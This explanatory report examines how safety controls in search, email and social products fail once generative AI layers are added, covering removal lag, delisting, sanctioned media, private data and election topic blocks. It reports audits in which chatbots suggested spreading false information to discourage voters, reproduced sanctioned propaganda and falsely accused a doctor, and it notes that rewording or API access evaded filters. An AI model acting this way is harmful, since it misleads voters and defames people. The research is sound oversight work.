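# Trust and safety regressions when generative AI is added to established search, email and social products

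## How established products enforce their rules, and what a language model layer changes

Trust and safety is the work internet companies do to keep harmful and illegal material away from their users. Over about two decades, search engines, email services and social networks have built up written rules, filters, lists of banned material and teams that handle complaints. More recently, the same companies have added generative AI to these products. Google Search shows generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above its links, and offers a conversational search page called AI Mode. Microsoft's office software has an assistant that summarises email threads, and several social networks have a built-in chatbot or image generator.

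Engineers designed most of the older protections to work on links, messages and posts. Only some of those protections carry over to text that a model writes. When one stops working, the failure is called a regression, the software-testing term for something that an update has broken.

In this report, a surface is any place in a product where content reaches a user, such as a results page, an inbox or a chat window. An inherited commitment is a rule, promise or legal duty that applied to the product before the AI feature was added and that users or regulators still expect it to meet. A control is whatever enforces the commitment, either software or a person working through a queue of cases. The language model layer is the generative model between the product's stored content and its users, along with the model's instructions, its filters and the retrieval step that fetches material for it.

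### What a mature safety system contains

Enforcement starts with written policy, which is often less uniform than users assume. Google publishes two sets of rules for Search. The first covers everything that appears there, including ordinary links, and is fairly permissive. Google blocks results that lead to child sexual abuse imagery, may remove personal information that exposes someone to identity theft or similar harm, and acts against spam and on valid legal complaints, but otherwise leaves most of the web alone. The second set applies to "search features", such as information panels, autocomplete suggestions and spoken answers, and is much stricter. For instance, it bars material that contradicts medical consensus, so a page claiming that celery juice cures diabetes can rank as a link but isn't allowed in a panel. Google reasons that people may take the way a feature presents material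 as a sign of quality or credibility.

Software does most of the enforcement. The simplest kind is a blocklist, a list of web addresses, senders or phrases that the product refuses to show or deliver. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely a new post, message or account is to break a rule. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a workshop study with 43 specialists, describes classifiers and user reports as the usual defence against hate and harassment, which take too many forms for a fixed list to catch. To counter scams, platforms run classifiers on accounts as well as content.

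Hash matching detects uploads of material that somebody has already identified as illegal. The software reduces an image to a perceptual hash, a short string of numbers that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, and compares it with a shared list. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children circulates hashes of abuse images among platforms, and it received more than 20 million reports of such material in 2024. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, does the same for violent extremism; in early 2024 its database held over 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. The method depends on the same material recurring, and Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that, historically, several hundred thousand abuse images circulated repeatedly. An image generator makes a new image each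 time, and matching can't find it because its hash isn't on the list.

Workplace software relies more on access permissions, which determine whether a particular person can access a particular document. Organisations add sensitivity labels (tags such as "Confidential" that other software is meant to obey) and data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which stop people or programs from processing or sharing sensitive items.

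Age settings act on an account or a device, and may not control individual features within a product. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that rates media for families, found in July 2026 that parents and schools could block Google Search altogether but had no setting to give a child Search without AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Established products rely on people as well as software to enforce their rules. At Google, human reviewers who find that a site's pages are spam can issue a manual action, which is a penalty against the site. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the public rules of 40 social platforms for *Governance of AI-Generated Content* and found that the platforms combine automatic detection with human review and user reports. Penalties range from a warning flag on a post to removal of the post or restriction of the account. In an appeal, a user asks the platform to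 reverse its decision, but platforms publish much less about appeals than about what they prohibit.

Legal teams usually act on a web address, sometimes only for one country or a particular search. Google removes links after valid copyright notices, and removes pages that glorify the Nazi party from its German service. Under EU data protection law, it also delists pages from searches for a person's name, but the pages stay online and can still appear for other queries. Staff check each request and often refuse. Where possible, Google displays a notice that results are missing and reports the removal to Lumen, a public database of removal requests.

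Nearly all of these controls need something fixed to act on, such as an address, a file or an owner. A generated answer has none of these until it appears, and the next person to ask may get different words. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) write in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, a policy report from the research group AI Forensics, that a platform can take down content that exists independently, but has to prevent or redirect generated content as the model creates it.

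### One search query, traced twice

Suppose someone types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" into Google Search as it worked before generative AI. Google has already crawled the web and stored the pages in an index. It retrieves the pages that match the query and ranks them. Along the way, spam systems demote or drop manipulative pages, SafeSearch filters out explicit ones, and any legal removals take effect. Google then displays a list of titles, short extracts and links. If Google later finds that one of those pages breaks a rule, it removes the link, which ends the problem in Search.

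Google's search system first determines whether to show an AI Overview at all. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company tunes this trigger to keep summaries away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. It may also withhold them on breaking news, and it tries to limit them where the web offers little good information.

If the system does go ahead, it then retrieves pages using a broader search than before. The model generates several related searches, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, Google suggests that the model might look up which weedkillers work best, how to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to stop them growing. The older ranking systems answer these searches from the same index, and a page is eligible only if Google has indexed it and could show it with an extract in ordinary results.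 This helps preserve some inherited commitments, because the model can't use these searches to retrieve a page that Google has dropped from the index.

Then software assembles the prompt, the full text that goes into the model. It contains the user's question, passages from the retrieved pages, and the company's standing instructions (the system prompt). Çetin and colleagues count the decision about how the software picks those passages as a form of moderation, since it affects which ideas reach the answer and how faithfully.

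The generation step has no counterpart in the old product. The model writes new sentences, drawing on the passages but also on patterns from its training data, and it can garble a good page. Search engines have had 20 years to develop ways of removing or blocking a site, but Çetin and colleagues argue that nobody can yet remove or block what a model has learned in training as efficiently or definitively.

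An output filter checks the draft against policy and can block or replace it. Çetin and colleagues consider this filter essential because none of the earlier steps can guarantee an acceptable answer to every prompt. Finally, the product displays the answer as a paragraph at the top of the page, with supporting links.

AI Mode departs further from the old path than AI Overviews do. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* reports Google's explanation that an AI Overview sits on top of the old retrieval and ranking system, while AI Mode handles longer queries and whole conversations. In Google's example, a user asks for a comparison of cats and dogs and then types "Which one lives longer?" The second question makes sense only alongside the first, so a control that reads one query at a time could not tell what it was about. That gap would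 matter much more for a dangerous subject.

Most of this comes from Google's own description of its design, which shows where the company intends the old controls to act but gives no failure rates for them.

### One email, traced twice

Email sent to a firm that uses Microsoft's hosted mail passes through a series of filters. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Protection overview*, connection filtering first checks the sender's reputation and rejects most spam. A malware scan then sends infected messages to quarantine, where by default only administrators can open them. Next, the system applies the firm's own rules, such as notifying a manager about messages from a specific sender. A content filter then checks the remaining messages for bulk mail, spam and phishing. Messages that aren't rejected end up in the inbox, the junk folder or quarantine, and a person who opens one reads the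 sender's own words.

When Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and other office programs, is added, the filters above still run when the message arrives. A second path begins a week later, when an employee asks Copilot what the supplier said about the delivery date.

The employee's question is the initial prompt. Copilot retrieves relevant emails, files, chats and calendar entries that the employee already has permission to open, and adds their text to the prompt. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The model then generates a reply, which Copilot processes with what Microsoft describes as responsible AI checks and security, compliance and privacy reviews before the result appears in Outlook. In Copilot Chat, a version that can't fetch a firm's emails or files on its own, the system stores both the prompt and the response for auditors before the user gets the answer, according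 to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*.

The first of two changes is timing. The mail filters made their decision once, when the message arrived, and recorded it largely by where they put the message. That decision protects the assistant's user only if retrieval takes it into account.

The other change concerns permissions. Before the assistant was added, the product only had to check whether an employee may open an email. Now it must also check whether software may extract the text and restate it elsewhere. For encrypted items, Microsoft separates the right to view from the right to extract, and requires both before Copilot will summarise. If the employee has only the right to view, Copilot can offer a link to the item but no summary. Microsoft describes the same behaviour for labelled files and emails that a DLP policy identifies. On paper, at least, this control has been deliberately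 adapted for the assistant.

### Five conditions for a control to survive

After a company adds a language model to a product, an existing control still protects users only if it meets all five of these conditions. The examples are all invented.

1. The new path has to run the control. *A toy shop's search box hides recalled products, but its shopping assistant reads the product database directly and recommends one.*
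2. The control has to recognise the new kind of object. *A forum's filter blocks links to an illegal pill seller, and the forum's chatbot prints the seller's phone number instead.*
3. It needs current data. *A newspaper deletes a false story on Monday, while its question-answering tool works from last week's copy of the archive until Friday.*
4. It needs an action it can take. *A classifier correctly flags a generated picture, but the only penalty in the system is to suspend the uploader, and nobody uploaded it.*
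5. Someone has to own it and see its failures. *Complaints about a travel site's AI summaries go to the hotel reviews team, who can't view the summaries and close every ticket.*

Outsiders can rarely confirm the first condition. Of the 40 social platforms that Gao and colleagues examined in 2025, 17 offered their own generative tools. Fourteen described controls on what those tools produce or on how users share it, and only LinkedIn and TikTok described an extra safety check when a user posts the result. The study covers published documents, so the other platforms may have such a check without describing it, but their users have to trust that it exists.

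Google's account gives some indication of the second condition. Google applies its general anti-spam protections to AI Overviews, but it also launched "tailored updates" specifically to keep spammy results out of them. It presumably would not have added these updates if the general protections had carried over intact.

A search engine has an advantage over a standalone chatbot on the fourth condition because it can fall back on its ordinary search results. When a query suggests that a person may be at risk of self-harm, Google aims for AI Mode to show a list of links and existing Search features instead of a generated answer.

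### What counts as a regression

A regression, then, is a commitment that fails more often on the new surface than it did on the old one. People often use the word, or a similar one, for two other situations.

A hypothetical social network forbids users to name children accused of crimes. If its filter catches such names in posts but its new chatbot gives them out freely, the rule still stands, but the network no longer fully enforces it. If the company instead announces that the chatbot may discuss anything already in the press, and the chatbot names children as a result, the company has changed the rule on purpose. Critics may find that decision appalling, but fixing the filter won't address their objection. The third case is a harm that only the new capability makes possible, such as a user depending so heavily on the network's new companion chatbot that she stops seeing her friends. No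 existing control has failed, because the old product had no companion chatbot and no rule about depending on one.

Depending on the case, the remedy is to repair the control, contest the decision or write a new rule. The cases are not always easy to separate, though. A broad old rule such as "no impersonation" clearly covers a new voice-cloning tool, even if no existing filter has ever handled a cloned voice. A company may rewrite its own policy but not a statute such as the EU's Digital Services Act, so a deliberate change can still break a commitment that already applied to the product.

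An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a product has lost a control or changed a rule, because either can lead to output that the product would not have displayed a month earlier. Distinguishing the two requires dated policy text or a statement from the company. Even that may not be enough, because, as Çetin and colleagues note, companies can revise a system prompt rapidly and users never see it.

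Applying any of these labels to a failure requires a baseline, a measurement of how often the old surface broke the same rule. Suppose a tester puts 1,000 health questions to an AI search feature and finds 20 answers that contradict medical consensus. If the extracts that the search engine used to show above its links broke the rule 35 times on the same questions, the new feature is an improvement. If they broke it twice, the failure rate has risen tenfold.

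When testers compare AI answers with an older surface, the choice of surface matters as much as the count. Google's medical consensus rule applies to its search features but not to its ordinary links, so a tester who compares AI answers with those links is using a baseline the rule never covered. Google says AI Overviews follow its general content policies and "some" of its policies for search features, so an outsider has to work out which feature policies apply before they can tell what Google has committed to.

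Totals can also mislead. Twenty failures before and twenty after may be different failures, with one group of users newly protected and another newly exposed. A paired test can show this by giving the same inputs to the old and new surfaces and comparing the results case by case. It requires the old surface to be still running, or at least a good record of what it showed. Google used side-by-side comparisons before it launched AI Overviews, but its 2025 account includes no results from them. Anyone outside the company who did not save the old pages has to reconstruct the baseline from archives and screenshots.

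## How removals, blocklists and site opt-outs reach or miss an AI search answer

When Google drops a page from its index, AI Overviews should lose access to the page too, because the summaries draw on the same index as the search links. But a removal applies to a web address, and a model can get the same information from another source.

Suppose a court orders Google to remove a page that falsely accuses a restaurant owner of poisoning a customer. The link disappears from ordinary search, but the accusation can survive in an AI answer in three ways. First, the AI feature may be using an older copy of the index, so the accusation lasts until Google refreshes that copy. This delay between a removal taking effect on one surface and on another is called propagation lag. Second, a blog may have repeated the story at an address the court didn't name. This is also a problem in ordinary search, but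 there the owner can see the blog's link and complain about it, whereas an AI summary may blend the blog with several other pages. Third, the model may have learned the story in training, which no change to the index can undo.

An outsider can sometimes tell these causes apart. If the accusation vanishes after a day or two, it probably came from an old copy. If a link beside the answer leads to the blog, the accusation clearly came from there. If the accusation persists and no page supports it, the model may have learned it in training or made it up, and either way the owner has no web address to report.

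### Spam penalties and crawler blocks

Most of what the public knows about lag in AI Overviews comes from screenshots posted by search consultants. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024) gathered several on 21 November, when Google was issuing manual actions under an updated rule on site reputation abuse. The rule targets outside companies that publish on a respected site to benefit from its ranking, such as a casino advertiser with a page on a medical site.

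Glenn Gabe noticed that AI Overviews still cited some penalised sites that had disappeared from the ordinary results. Jason Kilgore saw the same with Forbes Advisor on a search for "long term care insurance". Lily Ray's example was a page that the site itself had blocked through robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Ordinary results respected the block, but an AI Overview displayed the page with a description. One of the penalised links disappeared from its AI Overview later that day, and Ray's example was gone after about 24 hours. This suggests that the removals applied to AI Overviews but took effect late.

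These are practitioners' observations, not measurements. The consultants didn't record when each penalty took effect in ordinary results, so the length of the lag is unknown. They also didn't count how many removed pages disappeared from both surfaces at the same time.

In 2026 Search Engine Roundtable reported that Gabe thought the lag had gone. Gabe said removed sites used to stay in AI Overviews or AI Mode for "a few days", but one newly removed site was missing from both. One site is weak evidence, because if the lag varies, some removals would have looked immediate in 2024 as well. Gabe's check also did not cover pages blocked through robots.txt. A day's delay hardly matters for a casino advert, but it could matter a great deal for a page that publishes the home address of someone hiding from a violent partner. None of the published examples involve a removal of that kind.

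When a site breaks its spam policies, Google may rank it lower instead of removing it from the results. Demotion works in ordinary search because few people scroll far down a list of links. AI Mode, however, runs several related searches at once, and Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) describes it as finding more supporting pages than was previously possible. A demoted page could therefore be more likely to contribute to an AI Mode answer than to attract a human reader. This is an inference from the design, and Google publishes no figures that would confirm or refute it.

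Until May 2026, Google's written spam policies did not mention AI Overviews or AI Mode. On 15 May, Google clarified that the policies cover all of Search, including generative AI responses, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. Its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate those responses.

PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, points out that the update introduced no new rules. Google had already said in 2025 that its anti-spam systems protected AI Overviews, so the software may not have changed. But an outsider who finds a spammer's page in an AI Overview can now call it a breach of written policy.

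Enforcement may take longer. PPC Land reports that practitioners found in May 2025 that a company could publish an article ranking itself the best in its field, and AI Overviews would cite it as an authority. Google's record with earlier rules suggests that detection can lag behind policy. Google introduced the site reputation rule in March 2024, started manual enforcement that May, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025.

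Since 28 August 2026, the penalty for breaking the site reputation rule has also depended on where the user is. Google can still take manual action against the offending pages, but that action has no effect for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). There, Google may rank those pages separately from the rest of the site. Google changed the policy deliberately, so if a casino page appears in an AI answer in Madrid but not in Toronto, the control may be working as intended.

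### Opt-outs for publishers

Publishers have had no way to keep pages out of Google's AI answers without also harming their ordinary search listings. AI Overviews use only pages that Google could show with a snippet, so a publisher could keep a page out by forbidding snippets, but its ordinary listing would then lose its description too. Leaving the index altogether would remove the link from Google's results.

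On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a more precise remedy. Its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, and to explain clearly how it uses that content. The order covers AI features for British users, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Williams, in *Google must allow publishers to opt out of AI search results*, reports that Google has nine months to make the changes, so the deadline falls in early March 2027.

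PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google accepted that it could build controls for individual pages but said it would need the full nine months. The company expected to launch parts of the new control in June 2026. A separate setting, Google-Extended, already operates worldwide and covers training.

The British opt-out is a new right, so its absence from earlier versions of AI Overviews is not a regression. Once it exists, it will have the same limits as other controls that apply to specific web addresses. A newspaper that opts out withholds its own pages, but the model can still draw on another site that rewrites the newspaper's stories. Content that Google added to a model before the publisher opted out is even harder to withhold, and the CMA had to consider whether removing it was feasible.

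### Which content policy covers an AI answer

Google never removes most bad pages from its index, because it applies its stricter content policies to search features and not to ordinary links. AI Overviews retrieve pages from that index and show the result in a separate, prominent box, so it matters which policies apply to that box.

AI Overviews and AI Mode follow Google's overall policies but only "some" of the stricter ones. For AI Overviews, Google mentions the rules for autocomplete and featured snippets (extracts shown above the links), particularly those on explicit, graphic or harmful content, but it doesn't give a full list.

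Google's policy page doesn't supply one either. Its description of the features that the stricter rules cover doesn't mention AI Overviews. A separate list of rules for particular features includes featured snippets and Google News but not AI answers. Many of the rules on the page date from 2022 or 2023, before AI Overviews launched at scale.

One of the feature rules bars content that primarily advertises a product or service, including a company's contact details and links to other websites. If Google's spam systems miss the article in which a company ranked itself the best in its field, the overall policies allow the article to appear as an ordinary link, but the advertising rule would probably keep it out of a panel. Nobody outside Google can tell whether an AI Overview that relies on the article breaks a rule, because Google hasn't said whether the advertising rule applies to AI Overviews.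 It also hasn't said whether the rule on medical consensus does.

Enforcing the stricter policies also differs from removing a link, because the offending page stays in the index and the software has to recognise the forbidden claim each time a model restates it, possibly in new words. Google says it designs its systems to block violations automatically and takes action when one gets through, but it doesn't specify the action.

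### Delisting by name

Delisting under European data protection law hides a link only in searches for a person's name, so it depends on the query as well as the address. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, summarised the delisting duties in a June 2026 factsheet.

According to the EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a delisting request needs one of six legal grounds. The search engine can refuse if one of five exceptions applies, most commonly freedom of expression and information. When people object because of their particular situation, the search engine must delist unless it demonstrates compelling grounds for keeping the link.

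The factsheet gives examples of when a search engine should delist a page and when it may refuse. A search engine should delist a company directory that still names an employee who left ten years ago. It should normally delist an embarrassing forum post that someone who is now an adult wrote at 14. It may refuse a request from a senior official who wants to hide an article about a recent corruption scandal.

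Rules that delist pages only from searches for a person's name are hard to apply to an AI answer. Suppose a search engine has delisted an article about the bankruptcy of a builder called Anna Holm from searches for her name. A user asks an AI search page, "Is Anna Holm a reliable builder?" The system generates several related searches, including "builder bankruptcies in Malmö". That search doesn't contain her name, so the article can legitimately appear in the results. The model finds her name in the article and includes the bankruptcy in its answer.

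In this invented example, every search complies with the rule for links, but someone who asks about Holm by name still gets the delisted story. To prevent this, the search engine would have to apply the delisting to the user's original question and to names mentioned earlier in the conversation. Google's 2025 account of AI Mode explains how it generates related searches and carries context between questions, but doesn't cover delisting.

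The EDPB factsheet doesn't mention generated answers. As of early December 2026, no known decision by a data protection authority has applied delisting to a generated answer.

The right to erasure should arguably extend to AI summaries. In *Voraussetzungen eines Auslistungsanspruchs gegen Suchmaschinenbetreiber* (2023), a judgment on search results, the Munich regional court LG München I interpreted the right according to its purpose. It held that the right includes delisting regardless of the technical implementation, because the technology keeps changing and the people affected can't assess it. A lawyer could use that reasoning against an AI summary, but the case was not about one.

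Publishers can't use Google's takedown notices to compile a list of their delisted articles and check whether the contents reappear in AI Mode. Google used to tell them which of their pages it had delisted. Following a decision by Sweden's data protection authority that took effect in December 2023, it now tells them only that a takedown has occurred, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices*.

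Delisting also requires a link to remove. In August 2026 a colleague warned a German doctor that AI Mode's answers accused him of a crime. *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports that the answers said he had sexually harassed his secretary, lost his job and received a suspended prison sentence. The events were real but involved another former professor at the same institution. The articles AI Mode cited didn't mention the doctor's name, so removing them from searches for his name would have made little sense.

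The doctor asked Google to remove the text, and in mid-September the company replied that it would take no action. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen prohibited Google from spreading three versions of the accusation, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court issued this provisional order without hearing Google, which can still challenge it. The order also comes from a civil court and concerns false statements, so it doesn't settle how data protection authorities should treat an accurate article that a search engine has already delisted.

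### Private phone numbers

In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that AI chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The article covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how chatbots can help someone find an individual's personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

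*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish case from later in the year, in which Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, received at least eight messages or calls between August and October from people trying to reach businesses he had nothing to do with. The first was from an angry customer who had ordered from an online pharmacy eight days earlier and wanted her money back. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, had given his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others wanted to buy a used mountain bike, ask about a mango order or have a car cleaned.

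When Fernando could identify the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had directed a cook looking for restaurant work to him. The errors also exposed private information about the people who contacted him. One woman who thought she was writing to a clinic sent him her name, her photograph and details of an intimate medical problem.

Google's "Results about you" tool monitors Search results for a person's phone number or home address, and the person can then ask Google to remove the results that contain them. In *Stay in control of your personal information online* (Wong, 2026), Google says that more than 10 million people have used the tool and announces that it will also cover passport, driving licence and social security numbers, starting in the United States.

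The announcement refers only to search results and leaves unclear whether the tool checks AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini chatbot. Google's overall content policies, as written, apply to content anywhere in Search and allow the company to remove personal information that creates a serious risk of harm. They should therefore cover a phone number in an AI Overview, even if the tool doesn't check there.

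For Fernando, the tool would help only if the model had retrieved his number from a page that Google could remove from its results. If the model had reproduced the number from its training data or generated it by chance, there would be no result to report. Monitoring is also harder because the number appears in a stranger's private conversation. Fernando found out because the pharmacy's customer sent him the screenshot. His case shows an error in Google's model but not necessarily a regression in Google Search, since Pérez Colomé identifies the source as a conversation with Gemini Flash, not an AI Overview.

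### Sanctioned Russian media

The EU began sanctioning the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Enforcement depends heavily on blocking their websites, and it was patchy even without AI. In August 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, published *Auditing the EU's ban of Russian state media 3 years on*. The study identified 58 web domains linked to 26 sanctioned entities. Its analysts tried to open the sites through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries, and the providers blocked fewer than a quarter of the attempts.

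Sanctioned Russian outlets are still accessible in the EU partly because the sanctions name them without listing their domains, as study author Pablo Maristany de las Casas explains in Ukrainska Pravda's *Sanctioned Russian media still accessible in EU* (2025). The outlets also use mirror sites, which the German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes as identical copies on domains that nobody has blocked.

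The study is a useful warning against assuming that the old protections worked well. But it tested internet providers, so it isn't quite the right baseline for AI search. For that, a tester would need to know how often ordinary search results in the EU showed articles from sanctioned outlets.

ISD turned to chatbots in October 2025 with *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). Researchers wrote three questions on each of five subjects related to the war in Ukraine: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. On each subject, one question was neutral, one leaned towards a pro-Russian view, and one explicitly demanded material to support such a view. They translated the English questions into Spanish, French, German and Italian and put all 75 versions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, which gave 300 responses. They used new accounts and connected through countries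 where people speak the relevant language.

About 18% of the responses cited at least one source that the researchers attributed to the Russian state. The rate varied widely with the wording of the question, from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for leading ones and 24% for those that demanded support for a fixed view. Language made less difference, with 12 of 60 responses citing such sources in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in French and German. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources. Gemini cited the fewest and was the only one of the four to refuse some questions on safety grounds, although it didn't always link to the sources it mentioned.

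ISD's 18% figure covers official government channels, state-controlled media and sites with covert links to the state. Only some of these are under EU sanctions, so the figure isn't a rate of sanctions violations. Two-thirds of the questions were also slanted towards a pro-Russian answer, so the average is a poor measure of what ordinary users see. The 11% figure for neutral questions is a better guide, but it comes from only 100 responses.

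In one of ISD's examples, ChatGPT answered questions in Italian, Spanish and German by citing an English-language RT article that an Azerbaijani website had republished. A filter that blocked only RT's own domains would have missed it. Grok cites individual posts on X, including some by RT journalists. To catch such cases, a control has to recognise the article or its author as well as the web address.

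By contrast, only two links led to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that earlier research had often found in chatbot answers. The study therefore offers little evidence that this network in particular had flooded the chatbots' sources.

Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* describes a 2026 study by the British think tank Demos. Researchers took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. They wrote questions about the claims in English, French and German and put them to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

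In 52% of responses, the models rejected or debunked the claims. In 16.6%, they endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or presented the group's work as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without telling the user that a sanctioned source was involved. The researchers chose the group's own stories, so these figures measure how the models respond to questions about its propaganda, not how often that propaganda reaches people who ask about something else.

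The companies also objected to the choice of models. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a model available only to developers, which OpenAI had since retired, rather than the public version of ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished assistant. These objections are reasonable if readers treat the results as a test of consumer products, since a company can add filters and instructions to a raw model before the public uses it.

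Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press freedom organisation, tested chatbots in June and August 2026. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised material from sanctioned outlets and supplied links and extracts, without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's assistant resisted at first but eventually provided the material. Only Meta AI refused throughout, which RSF took as evidence that compliance is technically possible. OpenAI said it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at them. The account gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show which of the other assistants was most likely to reproduce the material.

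A traffic estimate suggests that people follow such links. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users* (2026) reports Insight News Media's finding that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last three months of 2025. But visits from outside the EU would not have breached its sanctions.

It isn't clear exactly what the sanctions require of an AI answer either. ISD asked the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a sanctioned outlet. A summary without a link is an even harder case, because the user receives the outlet's claims without being directed to its website.

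Most of the systems in these studies were standalone chatbots or raw models, and none was AI Overviews or AI Mode, so the evidence on search features is indirect. AI Overviews might be better at excluding RT's own website, because they can use only pages eligible for Google's ordinary results. This would not apply to the copy on the Azerbaijani site unless Google had removed that too. RSF's results are more directly relevant to social networks, because Grok, which reproduced sanctioned material, is part of X, and Meta AI, which refused to, is built into Facebook and Instagram.

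## Topic restrictions in AI search: elections and health

After a company removes a page or blocks an outlet, its AI feature can still discuss the same subject using other sources. On a few subjects, companies have gone further and stopped the feature from answering. Google restricted election questions in its Gemini chatbot in 2024 "out of an abundance of caution", according to Field in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. Google's AI usually answers health questions, but the company has withdrawn individual answers after complaints.

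### How a topic block works

A topic block is usually a program separate from the model. A classifier scores the user's question, the draft answer or both for risk, and if the score passes a threshold, the product displays a stock message instead of the answer. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in Bing search (not the office assistant of the same name) used this message: "Looks like I can't respond to this topic. Explore Bing Search results."

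In *Chatbots*, a July 2024 report for AI Forensics, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues concluded that Copilot's refusal came from a layer added to the model, because the refusal had its own label in the web page's code and its wording never changed. A model writing its own refusals would probably have varied the wording.

A search page can also leave out the AI answer and show only ordinary results, so the user may not notice any restriction. Google sometimes does this after the model has written the answer. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) collected results pages for 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care and found 157 AI Overviews in the pages' code that Google had not displayed. About 16% of the hidden answers had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and the hidden answers often contained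 anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

The alternative is to train the model further on selected examples. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call this "passive" moderation and call blocking by a separate layer "active" moderation. Training can produce more useful answers than a stock refusal, such as a correction of a false claim about voting machines, but its effects are harder to limit to the intended cases. After Google tried to make Gemini's pictures of people more diverse, a request for a pope or a Nazi officer could produce an image of a Black woman.

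A block is easier to add and remove, but it works only where the company installs it. Romano and colleagues used developer APIs to send ten English prompts about election campaigning to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models. Gemini's website refused all ten prompts, but none of the models blocked any of them through the APIs. One prompt asked for a strategy to dissuade Dutch people from voting, and five of the models supplied methods. A company that builds the same model into a search page therefore has to install the block again.

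### The 2024 election audit

AI Forensics found factual errors in about 30% of Copilot's answers about the 2023 Swiss and German elections. In spring 2024, it worked with the Dutch broadcaster Nieuwsuur to test whether chatbots would help with dishonest campaigning. Asked how to discourage Dutch voters, Copilot suggested spreading "deliberately incorrect information" about the EU through anonymous channels. Microsoft and Google began blocking election questions after these findings and a European Commission inquiry to Bing.

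Romano and colleagues tested Copilot's block on 17 and 18 July 2024. They wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask, half about that year's European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election, and prepared each in ten languages. An automated system submitted every version to Copilot twice from Dutch IP addresses, making 2,000 queries in total. The researchers calculated the moderation rate, the share of prompts that Copilot refused to answer.

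Copilot's refusal rate on the EU questions ranged from 93% in English to 23% in Greek, according to Stanusch and colleagues' later account (the original report gives 90% for English). On the US questions, the range was 96% in English to 20% in German. The number of speakers doesn't explain the differences. German has more native speakers in the EU than any other language, yet Copilot refused only 28% of the EU questions in German, compared with 80% in Polish.

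Small changes in wording also affected the refusal rate. In a separate test in five languages, Copilot refused 81% of prompts containing "European parliamentary" but 62% when the researchers replaced that phrase with "Euro". This suggests that the classifier depended partly on particular words.

The researchers also entered 100 prompts by hand into Gemini and ChatGPT. Gemini refused 98 of them and answered the other two with mostly irrelevant YouTube Music links. ChatGPT had no election block and answered most of the prompts in detail.

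Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues repeated the 50 EU questions on Copilot by hand in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. The English moderation rate had fallen from 90% to 30%, and the Polish rate from 80% to 28%. Copilot now answered most of the questions in all four languages, so the gap between them had nearly closed. The researchers found the change by chance.

### What a moderation rate leaves out

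The fall may have been deliberate, although it looks like a safeguard failing. The European election took place in June 2024, before the first test, and Microsoft may have lifted a temporary restriction once the vote was over.

Evidence from Germany fits that explanation. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, by the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, examined how Copilot handled three German state elections in September 2024. In August, Copilot blocked about 35% of the group's questions. After AlgorithmWatch reported this to Microsoft, the rate rose to about 80%. Microsoft was therefore tightening the block for current elections only weeks before the AI Forensics researchers found it much looser for a past one. This evidence is circumstantial, because an accidental failure in the EU block would have produced the same figures.

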